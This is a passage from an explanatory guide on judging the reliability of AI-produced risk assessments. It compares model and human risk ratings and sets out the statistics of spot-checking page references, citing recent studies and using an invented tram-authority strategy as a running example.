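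The people's ratings averaged 3.60 and the models' averaged 1.94. The models' average was lower in all 18 scenarios, but the two sets of averages had a correlation of 0.81, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly.

| Rater | Average rating (0–10) | Correlation with people's averages |
|---|---|---|
| 50 people | 3.60 | – |
| ChatGPT 5 | 2.92 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.87 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.73 | 0.63 |
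| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.69 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.50 | 0.71 |

Pinto and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate risk. This assumes the human raters were right, but the scenarios were invented, so there are no outcomes to check the ratings against. The researchers recruited the raters through social networks and personal contacts, and only 21 of the 50 worked in information security. The 32 senior staff and specialists gave a slightly higher average, 3.87, so inexperience is less likely to explain the gap. Perhaps people with experience of such questionnaires discount a partner's favourable answers about itself.

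This task is quite different from reviewing a strategy. The raters received all the relevant facts in a few sentences, so they didn't have to combine information from different pages or check that something was missing. The partner's answers were also mostly reassuring, and people's average rating exceeded 5 in only one scenario. The study therefore provides little evidence about how models rate grave risks.

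### Why correlation can hide a wrong level

A correlation measures whether two sets of scores move together in a straight line, so adding three points to every score in one set doesn't change it. Suppose experts rate five risks in the invented strategy 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and a model rates them 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The correlation is a perfect 1, although every model rating is three points too high. If the authority's board discusses every risk rated 7 or more, it will discuss three of the five if it uses the model's ratings and none if it uses the experts'.

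The table shows the same separation between correlation and average level in real data. Gemini's ratings had the highest correlation with the people's ratings but averaged almost two points lower. ChatGPT's average was closest to the people's.

Model ratings that correlate with people's are therefore useful for deciding which risks to examine first, but any rule with a threshold also needs the ratings to be at the right level. Adding a fixed correction only partly solves this. Models rated risks 1.66 points lower than people did on average, but the gap was 2.52 for a scenario about a hardware inventory and 0.28 for one about staff training. Adding 1.66 to every model rating would leave the hardware scenario 0.86 points too low and the training scenario 1.38 points too high.

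Models sometimes err on the high side. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), a study of risk assessments for merchants, models graded the quality of the assessments an average of 0.46 points higher than 26 payment experts did. The higher grades reflect leniency rather than alarm about risk, which is a reason to be wary when a model approves another model's assessment.

### Numerical estimates from simulated experts

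The Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, is a way to estimate quantities that nobody can measure directly. Experts separately write down their estimates and reasons, a mediator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replaced the human experts with a language model that played five experts with different backgrounds.

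The first test of the method had panels of simulated experts predict how often AI agents succeed at hacking tasks, where the true rates were known. Predictions from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98, with average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. The simulated experts were worse at estimating their own uncertainty. Across the models tested, the ranges they gave as plausible contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the set of tasks.

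Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies that had used human experts. In one, by Murray and colleagues (2025), two panels estimated the chance that an attacker with AI help would succeed in developing malware. Their estimates differed by an average of 16.6 points. GPT-5.1 differed from the panel with the higher estimates by 5 points, and therefore from the other by at least 11.6. Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than either panel but ranked the five scenarios in the same order, so its ratings could look too high or merely cautious depending on which experts one trusts.

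The simulated panels were much further from the experts on sea level rise. Both models estimated that melting ice sheets would add about 65 millimetres by 2050 under strong warming, while the human panel estimated 120 millimetres.

The third study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), concerned ransomware. One question about the size of the payment gave the share of victims who pay (30%) and their average payment ($550,000). Four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from the product of the two numbers, $165,000, instead of the average payment. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median.

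These human and simulated experts assessed a defined quantity using prepared evidence. A model that reviews a strategy has to choose the evidence itself, and "severity high" usually isn't defined. If a slightly ambiguous question about a sum of money can mislead four out of five simulated experts, an undefined rating is unlikely to mean the same thing throughout a list of 20 risks.

### From policy documents to survey answers

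Cole, Deschryvere and colleagues (2026), in *From Policy Documents to Structured Survey Responses*, used texts that are much more like a strategy document. GPT-4o read web material on 845 innovation policies from six countries and filled in a survey that national experts had already completed. On structured indicators, the researchers report 95% agreement for target groups, 85% for policy instruments and 84% for themes.

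These percentages are less impressive than they appear, because a policy counted as a match if the model and the expert shared at least one label. The model assigned 2,336 labels for policy instruments and the experts 1,281, so the model had many chances to match. Agreement was highest for clearly defined labels, such as tax relief for companies' research, and lowest for vague ones, such as "public research debates".

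The descriptions of each policy's objectives differed more. GPT-4o, which also did the comparison, found high overlap in 41% of cases and none in about 36%. The model's answers tended to describe procedures from the documents, while the experts described broader aims and effects on society.

Sorting text into categories is very different from judging harm. The study suggests that a model could label the grant risk "financial" fairly reliably, but it doesn't test whether the severity rating is right. The missing context matters more for a severity rating than for a category label. The finance director may know that the ministry has approved every such application for ten years, but a model that has only the strategy can't consider that.

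### A written scale and two independent raters

The simplest improvement is to define the ratings before anyone assigns them. For the invented strategy, "medium" could mean a loss of €5 million to €20 million or a delay of six to twelve months, with "low" below those figures and "high" above them. The scale should also specify whether to estimate losses before or after accounting for measures already in place, such as the approved loan.

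Fox and colleagues found that a written scale can greatly improve agreement between models grading the importance of medical details. Two models had an agreement of 0.18 without a scale, barely better than chance, while two models with one reached 0.66. The comparison also involved different models and details, so the scale may not explain the whole gain. Two clinicians later used the scale to grade separate sets of findings, 32 in all. Their grades matched the study's in 25 cases and were never more than one grade away.

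Concrete wording seems to make severity ratings more consistent. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), three models rated the severity of problems in medical answers. Their agreement was 0.71 for statements about doses, which are easy to recognise from the words, but only 0.31 for overconfident statements. A risk described as "serious reputational damage" will probably cause more disagreement than one described as "a delay of more than twelve months".

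Next, two people who know the authority should rate the 20 risks separately, without seeing the model's ratings or each other's. They should receive neutral descriptions of the risks, because a phrase such as "critical funding gap" reveals the model's rating.

Simple counts of agreement can mislead. Suppose the two people give the same rating to 12 of the 20 risks, and each of them rates ten risks high, six medium and four low. By chance alone they would agree on 38% of the risks (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), or about eight. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

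kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.60 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) = 0.35

If the two people agree on a risk and the model's rating differs, they should look for the premise that explains the difference. The model may have used a page they forgot. If the two people disagree with each other, the model's rating can't settle their disagreement, and they need to clarify the scale or the facts.

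### Repeated runs

Asking for new ratings in, say, five fresh sessions shows which ratings are unstable. The reader should keep the list of risks fixed, because otherwise changes in the list are hard to separate from changes in the ratings.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small models compared pairs of answers many times, and their verdicts changed in about 14% of repeats on average. For each model, verdicts changed in more than 20% of repeats on 8 of the 29 questions and never changed on many others. If a risk assessment follows this pattern, most of the changes between repeated runs will come from a handful of entries, which are the ones to discuss.

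A model can give consistent ratings that are wrong. The models in the cybersecurity study were consistent across sessions, but their ratings averaged 1.66 points below the people's. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, describes its models as "precise about scores that are wrong". It also found that much of the variation between runs came from a setting that controls randomness. Turning that setting down makes ratings look more reliable without making them more accurate.

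Averaging ratings from several runs has the same limitation, because it reduces random variation but not bias. Suppose a model rates risks two points too high on average, and its ratings also vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point. The typical error of a single rating is √(2² + 1²), or 2.24 points. For the average of five runs, it is √(2² + 1²/5), or 2.05 points.

Checking a judgement with a different model is a better test than running the same model again. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), agreement was 0.92 to 0.98 between runs of a single model and 0.78 between four different models. Giving the same model a different role is also a weaker test than changing the model. In Lorenz and Fritz's ransomware study, simulated experts with different roles on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round and by 0.5 after the mediator's summary.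 Experts with the same role on different models differed by 4.8 points in the first round and by 4.4 after the summary.

### The strongest case against a rating

For each risk rated high, the reader can give the full strategy to the model in a fresh session and ask for the strongest case that the rating is too high, with page references. For the grant, a good answer would point to the loan on page 38. Models can argue against almost anything, so a counterargument alone isn't evidence that the rating is wrong. It matters only if it refutes one of the premises behind the rating, and the reader has to check its page references too.

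The opposite request is worth making for risks rated low. A rating that is too low may do more damage than one that is too high, because nobody looks at a low-rated entry again.

Will Larson gives an example in *Reviewing a strategy with an LLM*, a draft chapter for a book on engineering strategy. He asked a model to look for reasoning errors and unsubstantiated claims in a strategy he had written with a model's help. The response identified an unsupported claim about how senior engineers spent their time and the lack of a plan for testing whether the strategy worked. Larson thought the missing plan was probably the most important gap.

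Larson also found that the model gave far too much feedback. He picked three points himself: measure whether a new review group was causing delays, start with a four-week pilot, and drop arbitrary targets such as 90% compliance. He then had the model rewrite the feedback around them. He didn't count false objections or compare the model with other reviewers, so his account is an example of a method, not evidence of its accuracy.

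### When the experts disagree

Expert ratings are often a poor standard for checking a model's ratings, because experts disagree with each other. In the cybersecurity study, people's ratings of the same scenario had an average standard deviation of 2.44 points, which is larger than the gap between the people's average and the models'. A model could therefore rate a scenario well below the people's average and still agree with many individual raters.

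*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) had 16 experts and a model score the same material on a five-point scale. Pairs of experts had an average correlation of only 0.158, while the model's correlation with the experts' average was 0.715. Comparing these two figures overstates the model's advantage, because averaging cancels out much of the noise in individual experts' scores. If all pairs of experts agreed equally well, one expert would have a correlation of about 0.34 with the average of the other 15. The model's correlation was still higher, but agreeing with the average of experts who barely agree with each other doesn't show that its scores are right.

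For the invented authority, a single rating of "high" can hide a dispute. If the finance director rates the grant risk high and the head of operations rates it medium because the old trams can run for another three years, the assessment should include both ratings and the head of operations' reason. The authority can then have an engineer inspect the old trams, which will do more to settle the rating than running the model again.

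## What one spot-check can establish

The quickest way to test an assessment's references is to pick one claim–page pair at random and open the page. Suppose a random-number generator picks pair 17 in the invented assessment, the claim that the new trams will cost €160 million (p. 22). Printed page 22 gives that price, so the pair passes.

The reader now knows that this pair is correct, so the 60 pairs can't all be wrong, but the pass rules out little else. If 6 of the 60 pairs are wrong, a random check still passes 90% of the time. If 30 are wrong, it passes 50% of the time, and if 57 are wrong, it passes 5% of the time. The check also doesn't detect missing risks or unsound ratings.

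### Several clean checks in a row

If a share p of the pairs is wrong, one random check passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent checks all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten clean checks, 0.05^(1/10) is 0.741, so the upper bound on the error rate is 25.9%. At any higher rate, ten clean checks in a row would occur less than once in 20 attempts.

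| Clean checks | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Shortcut: 3/n | Chance of this result if 10% of pairs are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | – | 90% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% | 59% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 35% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% | 12% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 4% |
| 59 | just under 5% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The first few checks lower the bound most. Going from one clean check to ten lowers it by 69 percentage points, while going from 30 to 59 lowers it by less than five. These figures assume a very long list. In a list of 60 pairs, the bound falls faster because each check removes a larger share of the unread pairs.

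A bound of 95% after one clean check means that the check alone can't exclude an error rate that high, not that 95% of the pairs are probably wrong.

### The rule of three

The shortcut in the table comes from taking logarithms of the first equation, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is roughly 3/n. This estimate is always slightly too high, and it is useless for one or two checks because it exceeds 100%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended that surgeons use the rule for series of more than 30 operations, at a time when some surgeons were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole surgery.

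The usual source for the rule is *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* credits them with proposing it, although Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, also cite a 1981 article by Louis.

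Hanley and Lippman-Hand imagine a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. None of the first 167 patients has a serious reaction, so the rule gives an upper bound on the risk of 3/167, or 1.8%. The old agent is known to cause such reactions in 0.15% of patients, so the new agent's risk could still be twelve times as high. Lowering the bound to 0.15% would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction. By the same rule, showing that fewer than 1% of a model's references are wrong takes about 300 checks without an error, five times the number of pairs in the invented assessment.

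### Error bars that shrink to nothing

Many published error bars come from a formula that fails when every check passes. If a share s of n checked pairs is correct, the textbook 95% interval is

s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

If the reader finds no errors, s is 1 and the square root is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100% whether they have checked one pair or 50.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show this happening on a real 20-question test of how well models use software tools, in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. (The formula relies on the central limit theorem, or CLT.) They also simulated 80,000 tests with 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Resampling the results, another popular method, also produced intervals that contained the true value less often than claimed.

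Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, a formula that allows for small samples, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every possible accuracy as equally likely. For 20 clean checks, both give a lowest plausible accuracy of 83.9%, or an error rate of up to 16%. This is slightly higher than the table's 14% because a two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% at each end. Either figure is reasonable if the reader states which method produced it.

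### What a pass or a failure adds to earlier evidence

A reader usually has some idea of how good an assessment is before checking it. Suppose the reader thinks it is equally likely to be good, with 95% of its citations accurate, or mediocre, with 70% accurate. Of 200 such assessments, 100 would be good and 100 mediocre. Checking one random citation in each would produce 95 passes from the good assessments and 70 from the mediocre ones, so 58% of the 165 passes would come from good assessments. Only 5 of the 35 failures, or 14%, would come from good assessments.

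A pass therefore raises the chance that the assessment is good from 50% to 58%, and a failure lowers it to 14%. A failure changes the chance more because correct pairs are common in both kinds of assessment, while wrong pairs are six times as common in the mediocre kind. About six passes offset one failure, bringing the chance to 51%.

This asymmetry holds only when errors are uncommon. If the reader were deciding between accuracies of 5% and 30%, a pass would be the less likely result and would change the odds more than a failure.

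Real assessments don't come in just two kinds, so statisticians often describe prior knowledge about a share with a Beta distribution. Beta(18, 2) gives that knowledge the same weight as 18 correct pairs and 2 wrong ones. Its mean is 18/20, or 90%, which matches the earlier rough estimate that a strong model cites the right page nine times in ten. Updating it only requires adding each new result to the count:

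- After one pass, the distribution is Beta(19, 2), with a mean of 19/21, or 90.5%.
- After one failure, it is Beta(18, 3), with a mean of 18/21, or 85.7%.

The total of 20 is a judgement about how relevant the published tests are to this assessment. A reader who thinks they have very little relevance might use Beta(1.8, 0.2), which has the same mean but the weight of only two pairs. One pass would then raise the mean to 93.3%, and one failure would lower it to 60%. A reader who can't defend any one total should try several totals and see whether the decision changes.

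### How much to rely on prior knowledge

Bowyer and colleagues prefer to assume no prior knowledge, so that the error bars reflect only the test results. They warn that a more specific starting assumption can be arbitrary, and that it gives the best error bars only if the information behind it is right.

Winkler and colleagues argue the opposite for cases with no observed errors. Treating every rate as equally likely means even odds that the true rate is above 50%, which nobody believes about serious reactions to a contrast agent. They instead assume an average risk of 0.15%, the old agent's rate, and a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, their 95% limit is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure.

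For page references, the disagreement matters much more after one check than after 20. For each starting assumption, the table shows the error rate that the true rate has only a 5% chance of exceeding.

| Result | Every accuracy equally likely | Beta(18, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| One clean check | 78% | 22% |
| 20 clean checks | 13% | 12% |

After one check, nearly all the reassurance in the right-hand column comes from the prior, which is based on tests of other tasks. It is fair to use that prior when deciding whether to keep checking. In a report to colleagues, it is safer to give the number of clean checks and the bound they imply, because readers can add their own prior knowledge.

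Winkler and colleagues also warn against using an upper bound in further calculations. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Her chance of having the disorder came to 1.8% using the rule-of-three bound for the test's false-positive rate, and 5.3% using the researchers' best estimate of that rate. The seemingly cautious bound therefore gave the more reassuring result. Similarly, multiplying 60 pairs by the 14% bound gives 8.4 wrong pairs, which is close to a worst case and shouldn't be reported as the expected number.

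### Checking the most striking claim

Most readers check a claim that surprises or worries them, such as the dependence on the grant, rather than one picked at random, so the calculations above don't apply to their choice.

Suppose 12 of the 60 pairs concern prominent facts that the strategy repeats in its summary, and the model got all 12 right. The six errors are then among the other 48 pairs. A reader who checks only prominent claims will find no errors, although 12.5% of the remaining pairs are wrong. Checking only prominent claims can also make the error rate look too high, since a claim may stand out because the model exaggerated it.

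### Mistakes by the checker

The bounds also assume that the reader notices every error. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering Systems* (2026) gives reason to doubt this. Models in that study invented bibliographic and structural details, including a reference to page 13 of a ten-page article. Experts evaluating the answers rarely noticed false citation details at first, and one noticed only because the error was in their own name. The experts found many more invented details once the researchers gave them a list of error types to look for.

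If a reader overlooks one wrong pair in five, an assessment with no correct pairs would still pass a single check 20% of the time, so one pass no longer rules out the possibility that every pair is wrong. Dividing the bound by the reader's detection rate corrects for missed errors in longer runs of clean checks. With a detection rate of 80%, the bound after 20 clean checks rises from 13.9% to 17.4%.

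Readers can also reject correct references, for example because they misread a table or open the wrong version of the file. When most references are correct, these mistaken rejections can make up a large share of all rejections, as they can with software checkers.

Reader error weakens the evidence from a failed check more than the evidence from a passed one. If a reader catches 95% of wrong pairs and rejects 5% of correct ones, a rejection in the earlier example lowers the chance of a good assessment to 23% instead of 14%, while a pass still raises it to 57%. Since one rejection can change a reader's opinion of the whole assessment, it makes sense to recheck the page before drawing any conclusion from the rejection.

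### Errors that come in clusters

Errors in model answers often occur together. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) examined 40 answers that three tools gave to questions about supplied documents. Only 12 contained invented or distorted content, but those 12 usually contained several instances, averaging from 1.5 per answer for ChatGPT to 4 for Gemini. The tools have changed since, but risk assessments could plausibly show the same pattern. If the model misreads the tram contract, it may get the date, supplier and price all wrong in one entry.

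Clustering doesn't invalidate a bound for this assessment if the reader draws individual pairs at random from all 60, because each wrong pair still has the same chance of selection. Clustering becomes a problem if the reader instead picks a few entries and checks every pair in them, because pairs from the same entry partly repeat the same information. Checking whole entries is quicker, though, since their pairs often concern neighbouring pages.

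Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of pairs checked per entry, and ρ is the correlation between pairs in the same entry. ρ is 0 if errors in different pairs are independent, and 1 if the pairs in an entry are always all correct or all wrong. Suppose a reader checks five pairs in each of four entries, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5, or 3, so the 20 checks give about as much information as 6.7 independent ones. If all of them pass, the upper bound is roughly 36% instead of 14%.

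Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this loss on tests of language models. In one test of 100 school maths problems, the score's standard deviation over repeated draws was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. The usual 95% intervals were about as wide in both cases, so those for the ten-template version contained the true score only 51% of the time.

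The correlation was about 0.74 for the maths templates but only about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software project. If it were that low for page references, a reader would lose little by checking whole entries instead of individual pairs. Estimating it would require assessments in which someone has checked every pair, so for now sampling individual pairs is safer.

### One check that reveals a fault in every reference

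A constant page offset is an extreme kind of clustering, so a single check can reveal a lot. In the invented strategy, file positions are four higher than the printed page numbers. If the model had used file positions throughout, the grant entry would cite page 35. A reader wouldn't find the grant on printed page 35, but would find it four pages earlier, on printed page 31.

Finding one passage exactly four pages before its cited page can be enough to suspect all 60 references. If 1,000 readers each check one random reference in a different assessment, and 200 of those assessments have a constant offset of four pages, the check will show that difference in 90% of the 200, or 180 cases. In the other 800, perhaps 1% of checks happen to show the same difference, which adds 8 cases. Of the 188 readers who find it, 180 (96%) therefore have an assessment with a constant offset. Finding the same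 difference for a reference in another chapter would remove most of the remaining doubt, and the reader could then subtract four from every page number.

A pass is just as informative about a constant offset. If page 22 contains the price of the trams as cited, such an offset is very unlikely, unless the price also appears four pages away. One pass is strong evidence against faults that would affect nearly every reference, such as different page numbering or the wrong file, but weak evidence about scattered errors.

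### An audit of 50 items

Qian and colleagues audited a larger sample, 50 of the 1,554 suspected citation errors that no checking system disputed. Their two annotators found no wrong labels, and the researchers report a range of 0 to 7.3% for the rate of wrong labels among all 1,554.

The one-sided formula above gives an upper bound of 5.8% for 50 clean checks. Most of the difference arises because the researchers used a two-sided Wilson interval. With no errors, its upper end is 3.84/(n + 3.84), where 3.84 is 1.96 squared. That gives 7.1% for 50 items and 7.3% for 49. The researchers' final count of confirmed errors includes 1,553 of the 1,554 suspected ones, so the annotators may have disagreed about one sampled item, which was then left out of the calculation.

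Even this small bound considerably affects some of the paper's other results. If 7.3% of the labels were wrong, those 113 references would be correct ones that every checking system had flagged. The researchers had confirmed only 450 correct references elsewhere, so adding these 113 would raise AtomCite's false-alarm rate from 5–12% to 24–30%, depending on the model. Its detection rate would change by less than one point, and it would still have the lowest false-alarm rate of the systems compared. A clean sample of 50 was therefore enough to support the ranking, but it left the false-alarm rate quite uncertain.

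The audit also shows that a result for one group can be badly wrong for a neighbouring one. Among 608 other suspected errors, which AtomCite had disputed using at least one of its models, the annotators found that 72.9% of the references were correct. Applying the clean result for the undisputed items to this group would have been wrong in most cases.

### This claim, this assessment, another run and other documents

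The same pass can support four conclusions, some much more strongly than others. The right-hand column of the table shows what would follow if the reader checked all 60 pairs and found them correct.

| Question | After one random pass | After all 60 pairs pass |
|---|---|---|
| Does the page support this claim? | Yes, unless the reader made a mistake | Yes, for every claim |
| How accurate are this assessment's references? | Not all are wrong; the upper bound on the error rate is 95% | 100% citation accuracy |
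| Will another run on the same strategy do as well? | Hardly any evidence | Encouraging, but the new list needs its own check |
| Does the model cite pages accurately in other documents? | Hardly any evidence | One good result from one document |

A second request with the same file and prompt can produce different risks, wording and page references, so the reader can't carry over verdicts on the old pairs. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing test results, cites earlier work in which two evaluations of the same model differed by more than the reported gap between two models. Verdicts on a fixed list vary much less. When Qian and colleagues ran AtomCite three times with Gemini, the verdict changed for only 5 of 916 pairs. But in a new assessment, the model chooses its claims again instead of starting from a fixed list.

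References that recur across runs may deserve more trust. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of 69,557 references to outside works, found that accuracy rose from 28.6% to 88.9% when a reference recurred in repeated runs. These percentages don't apply directly to page numbers in an uploaded strategy, which fail in different ways. A model could also give the same wrong page every time, for instance because the file's page numbering is misleading.

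The number of documents checked matters more than the number of pairs checked when a reader wants to draw conclusions about other documents. Suppose half of a model's assessments have a citation accuracy of 100% and the other half have 80%. A reader who checks all 60 pairs in one assessment will learn its accuracy, but won't learn that other assessments differ from it.

The design effect puts a number on this, with the whole assessment now taking the place of a single entry. The variance between assessments is 0.1², or 0.01, and the total variance of a single pair is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, so ρ is 1/9. The effective number of independent pairs is:

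60 / (1 + 59 × 1/9) = 7.9

Checking all 60 pairs from this assessment gives about as much information about the model's average accuracy as checking one pair from each of eight assessments. Even if this assessment had thousands of pairs, checking them all would give no more information than checking one pair from each of nine assessments. Checking three pairs from each of 20 assessments also takes 60 checks, but gives as much information as about 49 independent pairs.

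The reader can't tell from one assessment how much accuracy varies between assessments, so they have to get ρ from somewhere else. Qiu shows this with 40 programming tasks from a single software project. A common method estimates uncertainty by resampling whole projects, but with only one project there are no differences between projects to measure, and the method's intervals never contained the true score. When ρ was estimated from earlier results on the same test, about 95% of the intervals contained it. An organisation that keeps the results of its past spot-checks could estimate ρ from them in the same way.

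The earlier documents should resemble the new one. AtomCite's accuracy was about 95% on one of its two document collections and about 87% on the other, whose documents were longer and not all scans. Checks that found no errors in 20 short, plainly formatted reports would therefore be a poor guide to accuracy on a long strategy document full of charts.

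## Planning a larger check

To estimate how many of the 60 references are wrong, a reader needs to check a random sample. If the aim is to avoid a serious mistake, the reader has to check every claim the decision depends on, no matter how accurate the other references are.

Suppose the invented authority's board must decide whether to sign the tram contract, and 12 of the 60 pairs are relevant to that decision, including those about the price, the grant and the delivery date. A random sample of ten would contain only two of the 12 on average. Checking only those 12 would protect the decision from errors in them but wouldn't measure the accuracy of the other 48.

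### Keeping the two results apart

A reader with enough time can do both, but shouldn't merge the results into one percentage. Say the reader checks all 12 decisive pairs and finds three wrong, because the model misread a dense price table. Ten pairs drawn at random from the other 48 then contain one error. Of all 22 checks, 4 failed, or 18%. But each random pair represents 4.8 pairs, while each decisive pair represents only itself, so the estimate is:

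wrong pairs = 3 + 48 × 1/10 = 7.8, or 13% of the 60

Crayton's *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) shows how much results from the two kinds of sample can differ. Six models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, and an automatic scorer flagged answers that asserted facts about them. Crayton measured the scorer's precision, the share of its flags that a second language model confirmed. For one prompt, precision was .667 in an audit that deliberately included many difficult cases and .958 (23 of 24 flags) in a representative sample. Across each whole audit, precision was .681 and .870, respectively.

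The reference labels came from a model, and with only 24 flags the higher figure could plausibly be anywhere from .80 to .99. Still, both audits tested the same scorer. Difficult cases are useful for learning how it fails, but reporting its result on them as its normal precision would have made it look much worse than it was.

Researchers can correct for deliberate selection if they know each case's chance of selection. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used software to search the records of test runs for flaws in tests of AI agents. Flaws were rare, so they aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged records per test, then weighted each record by the inverse of its chance of selection. The factor of 4.8 above makes the same correction. A reader who picks whichever claims look suspicious can't correct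 for that selection, because nobody knows what chance the other claims had of being picked.

### How many checks a list of 60 needs

If 6 of the 60 pairs are wrong, ten random checks miss all of them only if all six are among the 50 unchecked pairs. The chance of that is:

(50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46 × 45) / (60 × 59 × 58 × 57 × 56 × 55) = 0.317

Ten checks therefore have a 68% chance of finding at least one error. Raising that chance to 95% takes 23 checks, or 29 in a very long list with the same error rate.

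| Wrong pairs among the 60 | Chance that 10 checks find one | Chance that 20 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 33% | 57 |
| 2 | 31% | 56% | 47 |
| 3 | 43% | 71% | 38 |
| 6 | 68% | 92% | 23 |
| 12 | 91% | 99.6% | 12 |

Auditors use this calculation in discovery sampling. They decide how many errors would be unacceptable, then choose a sample large enough to have, say, a 95% chance of containing at least one error if that many exist. If they find an error, they investigate further.

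Random checks can show that the list contains errors, but correcting the errors they find doesn't make the rest of the list correct. With 6 wrong pairs, 23 random checks find 2.3 of them on average and leave 3.7 in the assessment. Random checks also can't protect a decision that depends on one figure. If only that figure is wrong, the reader needs 57 random checks for a 95% chance of finding it (top row of the table), but only one if they look it up directly.

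### When the reader misses errors

These numbers assume that the reader recognises every error. Mohl and colleagues calculated how many records a reviewer must find clean to conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% contain a flaw. A reviewer who notices every flaw needs 59. One who misses half of them needs 119, because a 5% flaw rate then produces only 2.5% visible flaws:

(1 − 0.5 × 0.05)^n ≤ 0.05, so n = 119

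With a detection rate of 80%, the researchers plan for about 75 reviews. They also give 99 and 199 reviews for a limit of 2.5%, but their formula gives those numbers for a limit of 3%, and 119 and 239 for 2.5%. The calculation assumes that the records are independent and that someone verifies every suspected flaw, so no false alarms remain.

The detection rates of 50% and 80% are planning assumptions. When Mohl and colleagues compared their software with human reviewers, its detection rate ranged from 17% to 93%, depending on the model and the type of flaw. At 17%, the formula requires 351 reviews. The researchers acknowledge that even the human reviewers may have missed flaws.

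In the invented assessment with 6 wrong pairs, a reader who recognizes every wrong pair they check needs 23 random checks for a 95% chance of catching at least one. A reader who recognizes 80% of them needs 29 checks, and a reader who recognizes half needs 47.

For the decisive claims, a second reader helps more than a longer sample. If three of the 12 are wrong and a reader catches 80% of errors, one reader has a 49% chance of missing at least one. With two readers who make independent mistakes, the chance that both miss the same error falls to 12%. In practice the gain will be smaller, since both may overlook the same footnote.

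### How often people open citations

Many readers don't look at the source at all. In an experiment reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, they got answers with zero, one or five citations, which linked to either relevant or random web pages. Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or 9.8%. This figure is generous because it counts hovering over a citation to see the web address as a check.

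Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. The results only partly support the researchers' conclusion that even random citations raise trust. Participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. When they had looked at a random citation, they rated the answer 7.55 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers without any citation, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants who didn't move the mouse over a citation saw only a number in brackets, so they couldn't tell whether the source was relevant.

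People who checked also trusted the answers less. This doesn't show that checking lowers trust, because sceptical people may simply check more.

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) recorded hovering over references separately from opening them. They had 12 students use nine AI systems and asked them to judge whether the answers were accurate. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but the students hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Their satisfaction still averaged more than 4 out of 5 for most systems. The group was small, and the questions, such as why leaves change colour, had no consequences for the students.

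Higher stakes seem to encourage checking. In the survey for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% of respondents said that high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check. But professional duty doesn't guarantee that people will check. *GhostCite* (2026) surveyed researchers about references in scientific papers. Of the 30 peer reviewers, 23 said they don't check references thoroughly, and 39 of the 94 authors copied reference entries without checking them. A respondent in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) gave an understandable reason for not checking: "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI".

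### When a citation makes an error more convincing

Opening the source doesn't always help. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered 16 dermatology questions each. They first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with this help.

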